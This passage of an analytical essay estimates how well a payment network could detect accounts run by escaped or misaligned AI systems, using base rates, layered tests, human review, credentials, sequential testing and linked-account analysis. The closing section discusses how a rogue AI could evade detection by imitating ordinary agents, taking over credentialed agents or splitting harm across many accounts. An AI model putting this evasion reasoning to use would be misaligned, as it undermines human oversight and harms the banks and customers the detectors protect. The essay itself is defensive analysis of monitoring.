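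A second test can use slower and more expensive methods because it examines fewer accounts. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes a detector that runs in periodic batches on the output of a bank's existing rules. It argues that money-laundering detection seldom needs to be immediate, since regulators may allow 60 days to file a report. But a rogue AI could empty its account long before the 60 days are up.

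Tests that make the same mistakes are also poor at catching each other's misses. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common AI designs on security alerts, and all five missed the same 26 of 225 attacks. Designs with the same miss rates but independent errors would have shared at most about 22 misses. The researchers' own system, which must gather evidence before it closes an alert, caught 23 of the 26. A network would therefore gain more from adding a test that works differently than from adding another version of the one it has.

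### Human review as a test

A human reviewer is also a test, and probably not a very strong one. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that experienced security analysts catch 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alerts. These rates give a likelihood ratio between 2.8 and 4.5. The volunteers in the experiment on false intrusion alarms had a ratio of about 4, which suggests the estimate is reasonable.

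At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, reviewers in the reference case receive 8 rogue accounts and 10,000 innocent ones. If they catch 90% of real cases and reject 80% of false ones, they will correctly confirm about 7 rogue accounts and wrongly confirm 2,000 innocent ones. A network that closed every confirmed account would close about 280 innocent accounts for each rogue one. Reviewers who spend hours on a case should be more accurate, but each review would cost more.

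The ratio also depends on what the records contain. Begimher and colleagues tested an AI agent on 794 simulated security cases based on real incidents and found an overall ratio of 3.7. The ratio was 5.4 for misconfigured systems but only 1.8 for malicious files, where the logs contained little evidence. A bank also lacks evidence when it cannot see what a customer told an agent to do.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated adding reviewers. When analysts had time to review only 12% of alerts, the system acted on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, it acted on 88.5% of attacks and 0.7% of harmless events. The likelihood ratio rose from about 8 to 126, but the system missed four times as many attacks because the simulated analysts recognised only 90% of real attacks. The results also imply that these analysts wrongly confirmed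 only about 5% of false alarms, compared with the 20% to 30% that Begimher and colleagues estimate for real analysts.

People are worse at recognising rogue accounts when such accounts are rare, so it helps to put human review after the automated tests. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them. In the table above, 1% of the remaining accounts are rogue after two automated tests, and half are rogue after three. At the experiment's miss rates, reviewers would recognise 4.5 of the 6.4 rogue accounts left after two tests, and 4.8 of the 5.1 left after three. The third test discards some rogue accounts, but reviewers would recognise slightly more rogue accounts overall, and would check about 10 accounts instead of 646.

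Reviewers can also become too suspicious when real targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items without learning whether they were right. As clear examples became rarer, people began to count milder ones as targets. The effect is less reliable in visual search, but bank analysts also get little feedback, so they might start reporting agents that are merely unusual.

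### Screening fewer accounts

A network could instead exclude from screening the accounts it has good reason to trust. Suppose agents can carry a credential, such as a cryptographic signature that proves who runs them and on whose behalf. If credentials clear 99% of legitimate accounts and no rogue ones, the network screens only 100,000 legitimate accounts and 10 rogue ones. The base rate rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises 100 false alerts instead of 10,000, and precision rises from 0.08% to 7.4%.

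If five of the ten rogue accounts obtain credentials, the network would no longer detect them. The detector would flag four of the other five, at a precision of 3.8%. That is still almost 50 times the precision without credentials, but the network would catch half as many rogue accounts, and its operators might not realize it.

Such a failure is plausible because a credential proves identity, not good intentions. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, note that 14 of the September 11 hijackers had driving licences or identity cards from Florida or Virginia. Two of them had opened bank accounts in their true names. Similarly, a rogue AI that took over an approved agent would have that agent's credentials.

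The accounts without credentials may also be the hardest to judge. The makers of popular shopping assistants would probably adopt credentials first, but detectors seldom flag ordinary shopping. If half of the detector's 10,000 false alerts came from the 1% of accounts without credentials, excluding the other 99% from screening would only double precision, to 0.16%. For now, credentials would exclude very few accounts, since Arkose found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity.

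Exemptions tend to outlast the reasons for them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that security teams write exceptions into their detection rules to silence false alarms, and that these exceptions accumulate and persist. A reviewer who wrongly closes an alert misses one case, but an exception stops the rule from flagging any similar case. A network could reduce this risk by making credentials expire and continuing to screen trusted accounts at a stricter threshold. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, screening the 9.9 million trusted accounts would add only about 10 false alerts per sweep.

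### Starting from a lead

Police usually search for someone they already suspect. For example, agencies asked US banks about 6,883 subjects in fiscal 2025 through 314(a) requests, named after a section of the USA PATRIOT Act. According to FinCEN, an agency can make such a request only if it has credible evidence linking the person to terrorism or money laundering.

If every name went to all 13,887 participating institutions, they made about 96 million checks, and the 64,259 positive responses amount to one match per 1,500 checks. That hit rate is low, but checking a name takes little work, and the investigation before the search provides nearly all the grounds for suspicion. In a sweep, the network starts with no suspect, so the detector has to provide all the evidence.

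A lead can make even a mediocre detector useful. Suppose an AI company reports that an escaped model used a particular wallet, and the network finds 200 accounts that exchanged money with it, four of which are rogue. The starting odds are 4 to 196, about 20,000 times better than in the reference case. The detector in Project Hertha that used only the banks' data had a likelihood ratio of 78, so about 61% of the accounts it flagged in this group would be rogue, compared with 0.008% in a sweep of the whole network.

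The search would still miss the six rogue accounts that had no contact with the wallet. It would also fail if the wallet belonged to an exchange with millions of customers, because contact with it would then be very weak evidence that an account was rogue. And the search depends on somebody noticing and reporting the escape.

FinCEN's figures suggest that leads help in practice. Investigators had used 314(a) requests in 14 of the 37 successful prosecutions nominated for its law enforcement awards in fiscal 2025. Agencies nominate their best cases, so the share among all prosecutions is probably lower. The legal conditions for these requests may not suit rogue AI. A system that paid for servers with money it had earned might not be a legal "person" and might not be suspected of money laundering.

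### Evidence that builds up over time

A detector that is unsure about an account today can wait for more evidence. In sequential testing, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the network keeps a running likelihood ratio for each account. The ratio starts at 1. Each day, the network:

1. works out how much more likely the day's activity would be if the account were rogue than if it were legitimate;
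2. multiplies the running ratio by that number;
3. sends the account to a reviewer if the ratio has passed an upper limit, clears it if the ratio has fallen below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching.

Weak evidence can add up quickly. If a rogue account's activity on a typical day doubles the ratio, the account will pass a limit of one million in about 20 days. If a typical day multiplies the ratio by only 1.1, passing the limit will take about 145 days.

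The method also controls false alerts. If the network has calculated the ratios correctly, a legitimate account has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever passing a limit of one million, however long the network watches. The reference case would then produce no more than about 10 false alerts in total, whereas separate daily sweeps with a false-positive rate of one in a million and independent errors would produce about 3,650 a year.

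That guarantee fails if the network counts the same evidence repeatedly. A customer in another time zone may have an agent that is active every night. If the network treats each night as new evidence and doubles the ratio each time, the account will pass the limit in 20 days for one harmless reason. A long history of normal activity causes the opposite problem. If a rogue AI takes over an old account, the evidence from before the takeover counts in the AI's favour. The network could ignore older evidence, but then more innocent accounts would pass the limit.

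Waiting also gives a rogue account time to do harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a trade-off and calculates how long a company should wait before acting on an alarm about a user. The best policy was too complex for many situations, so the study also tested a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. For a payment network, the right wait would depend on how fast an account can send money. A wait of 20 days may be acceptable for an account that spends $50 a day, but not for one that could send $1 million in one night.

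### Evidence from linked accounts

Evidence can also build up across accounts. Suppose one escaped system runs 100 accounts with a common source of funds, and the evidence on each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. No reviewer would look at any of them individually. But if the evidence is independent, the likelihood ratio for the group is 1.1 to the 100th power, or about 13,800.

The network also has to count the innocent groups it tests. If it divides its 10 million accounts into 100,000 groups of 100, and one group is rogue, the starting odds are 1 to 99,999. A group with a ratio of 13,800 then has about a 12% chance of being rogue. Up to seven innocent groups could reach the same ratio by chance.

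There are many ways to group accounts, such as by source of funds, device, software or the day they opened. Each one adds innocent groups that can look suspicious by accident:

| Groups tested, one of them rogue | Innocent groups that could reach a ratio of 13,800 | Chance that a group with this ratio is rogue |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | up to 0.07 | 93% |
| 100,000 | up to 7 | 12% |
| 1 million | up to 73 | 1.4% |

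The network should choose its groupings before looking at the results, because an analyst who keeps regrouping accounts until something stands out will almost always find something.

Independence is an even more doubtful assumption for groups than for successive tests. A hundred innocent accounts that run the same assistant will have the same quirks. If they provide only as much information as 10 independent accounts, the true ratio is 2.6, not 13,800. Ordinary businesses, such as the operator on the Base blockchain that funded 337 wallets, also run linked accounts. A link between accounts is not suspicious by itself, but it lets the network combine other evidence about them.

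If the 100 rogue accounts were spread evenly over 10 banks, each bank would see 10 of them and get a ratio of 2.6. The banks could reach a ratio of 13,800 only by pooling their evidence. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering and terrorism. A June 2026 FinCEN fact sheet confirms that they can share signs of fraud in real time, according to Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026). Those signs include internet addresses and multiple accounts with similar identifying information, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). But sharing is voluntary, and although more than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, only about 1.4% of that year's SARs mentioned such sharing.

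### The dispute over mining data for terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies considered searching large databases for signs of terrorist plots. The dispute that followed covered many of the methods above, because terrorists are also extremely rare.

Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, of the Cato Institute, distinguished between two ways of using data. Investigators can follow links from a known suspect, or they can search everyone's records for a pattern that predicts terrorism. Jonas and Harper supported following links but argued that predictive searches would fail, for three reasons:

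- **There are too few examples.** Card companies learn from thousands of frauds a year, while major terrorist attacks happen every few years and differ from one another.
- **There are too many false alarms.** A search of 300 million Americans that was wrong about 1% of them would flag 3 million innocent people.
- **Looking for anything unusual is no substitute.** Many innocent people are unusual, and terrorists can act normally.

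Jonas and Harper's example of a failed search is more ambiguous than they suggest. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, wrote a program to find people with traits he associated with terrorists, including their religion and ethnicity. His final list had 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the names were wrong. But there were only 19 hijackers among about 300 million people, so someone on the list was about 66,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as someone picked at random, and investigators would have had to check only 240 people per hijacker. The example's main weakness, which Jonas and Harper also point out, is that Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how, so his list is poor evidence of what the program could have found beforehand.

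The main technical reply to such arguments came out three years before their paper. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) answered earlier critics who had made the same false-alarm calculation, objecting that it assumes a detector that judges each person separately, gives only a yes or no, and runs once. Its simulated detector gave each person a score, then replaced it with the average of that person's score and the scores of everyone linked to them.

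Averaging scores across contacts helps because an innocent person with an unusually high score probably has low-scoring contacts, while a terrorist's contacts may include other members of the same cell. The main simulation had 1,000 groups of five people, and 2% of the groups were terrorist cells. The average terrorist scored 1.5 standard deviations above the average innocent person, and half of each person's links went to members of their own group. The averaged scores were better than the original ones at every threshold.

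Suppose, as a simplification, that all five members of a group are linked only to one another. Averaging five scores leaves the gap between terrorists and innocent people unchanged but reduces the random variation by a factor of √5, so the gap measured in standard deviations grows from 1.5 to 3.4. At a recall of 80%, the likelihood ratio rises from about 3 to about 130.

| Share of people who are terrorists | Precision without links | Precision with links |
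|---:|---:|---:|
| 2%, as in the simulation | 6% | 73% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.013% |

Links therefore improve the odds by the same factor at both base rates, but at one in a million the detector would still flag about 7,500 innocent people for each terrorist. In the actual simulation, half the links led outside the group, so the gain was smaller.

Jensen and colleagues also tested whether a search could collect less data by working in stages. The simulated system looked up links only for the 2% of people with the highest scores, and then for their contacts. It needed complete records for about 10% of people, but was less accurate than a system with all the links.

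They wrote that their method hardly helps against someone who works alone, and that it can go wrong if innocent members of a group share misleading traits, because the whole group then scores highly. They also wrote that it fails if terrorists avoid contact with one another or create misleading links.

The two sides met more directly at a US Senate hearing in January 2007. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) used Jensen and colleagues' work to argue that Jonas and Harper had criticized a naive design. He said real systems start with a higher-risk group, test it in stages and follow links from confirmed cases to find those they missed. Because examples of attacks are scarce, he proposed detecting more common activities that precede them, such as identity theft and money transfers. Later research by the data-mining specialist Ted Senator had found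 that a staged design greatly reduced false positives with almost no missed cases, but that too was a model and not a working system.

Harper (2007), in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, replied that Taipale had only criticised the arguments against data mining, and that its supporters had to show it could catch terrorists. Senator (2007), in *Future Research Challenges and Needed Resources for Data Mining*, lists five US programmes that the government or the states cancelled between 2003 and 2007. The reasons given were mostly about privacy and security, so the cancellations are not good evidence of how accurate the programmes were.

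Jonas and Harper were right that a single search for an unfamiliar pattern would overwhelm investigators with false alarms. Jensen and colleagues showed that following links and searching in stages can greatly reduce the number of false alarms, but not that it can reduce them enough when the target is as rare as one in a million. The two sides agreed more than they admitted about the value of following links from known suspects. Jonas and Harper complained that in August 2001 the FBI had assigned only one agent to find Khalid al-Mihdhar, a known suspect. The September 11 hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and even a frequent flyer number, so following links from him and a second known suspect might have exposed the others.

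The shortage of examples is at least as serious for rogue AI, because banks have no confirmed cases. The argument about links may apply better to rogue AI than to terrorists, since copies of one escaped system might share money, software or computers. But a system with a single account and no accomplices would be like the lone terrorist in Jensen and colleagues' list.

### When rogue AI copies ordinary agents

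All these methods work only if rogue accounts differ from legitimate ones in some way the network can observe. A misaligned AI that imitated legitimate agents would reduce that difference. If the imitation were perfect, the detector would flag rogue and legitimate accounts at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and an alert would not change the probability that an account is rogue.

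Suppose the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and half the rogue accounts in the reference case become perfect copies. Recall falls from 80% to 40%, and precision from 7.4% to 3.8%. If all 10 become perfect copies, the detector will almost certainly find none of them. Either way, it still raises about 100 false alerts, so the number of alerts would not reveal the change.

More tests do not help if the AI can copy whatever they measure. If the ratios of two of the three tests fell from 100 to 1, the combined ratio would drop from a million to 100. Credentials and links would stay useful as evidence for longer if they were hard to fake. A lead from outside the network, such as a report from an AI company, does not depend on the account's behaviour.

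Taipale argued that a target's efforts to avoid detection also take work, create chances for mistakes and can themselves be noticeable. British forces in Northern Ireland, for example, watched the side roads near a roadblock for drivers who turned off to avoid it. Treating avoidance as a warning sign works only if innocent people rarely do it. Many customers' agents avoid identifying themselves to websites, so concealment alone is weak evidence that an AI agent is rogue.

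Keeping the tests secret would make them harder to copy, but Harper objected that secrecy prevents innocent people from challenging the results. If the network blocked a customer's agent by mistake, the customer might never learn why, and the network would lose a chance to discover the error.

Copying legitimate agents also limits what a rogue AI can do. An account that has to pass for a grocery assistant cannot spend $1 million on servers. If copying kept the harm from each rogue account to $10,000 instead of $1 million, the network would prevent 99% of the harm without finding any of the accounts. A rogue AI could still do $1 million of harm with 100 such accounts, but that would give the network more links to find.
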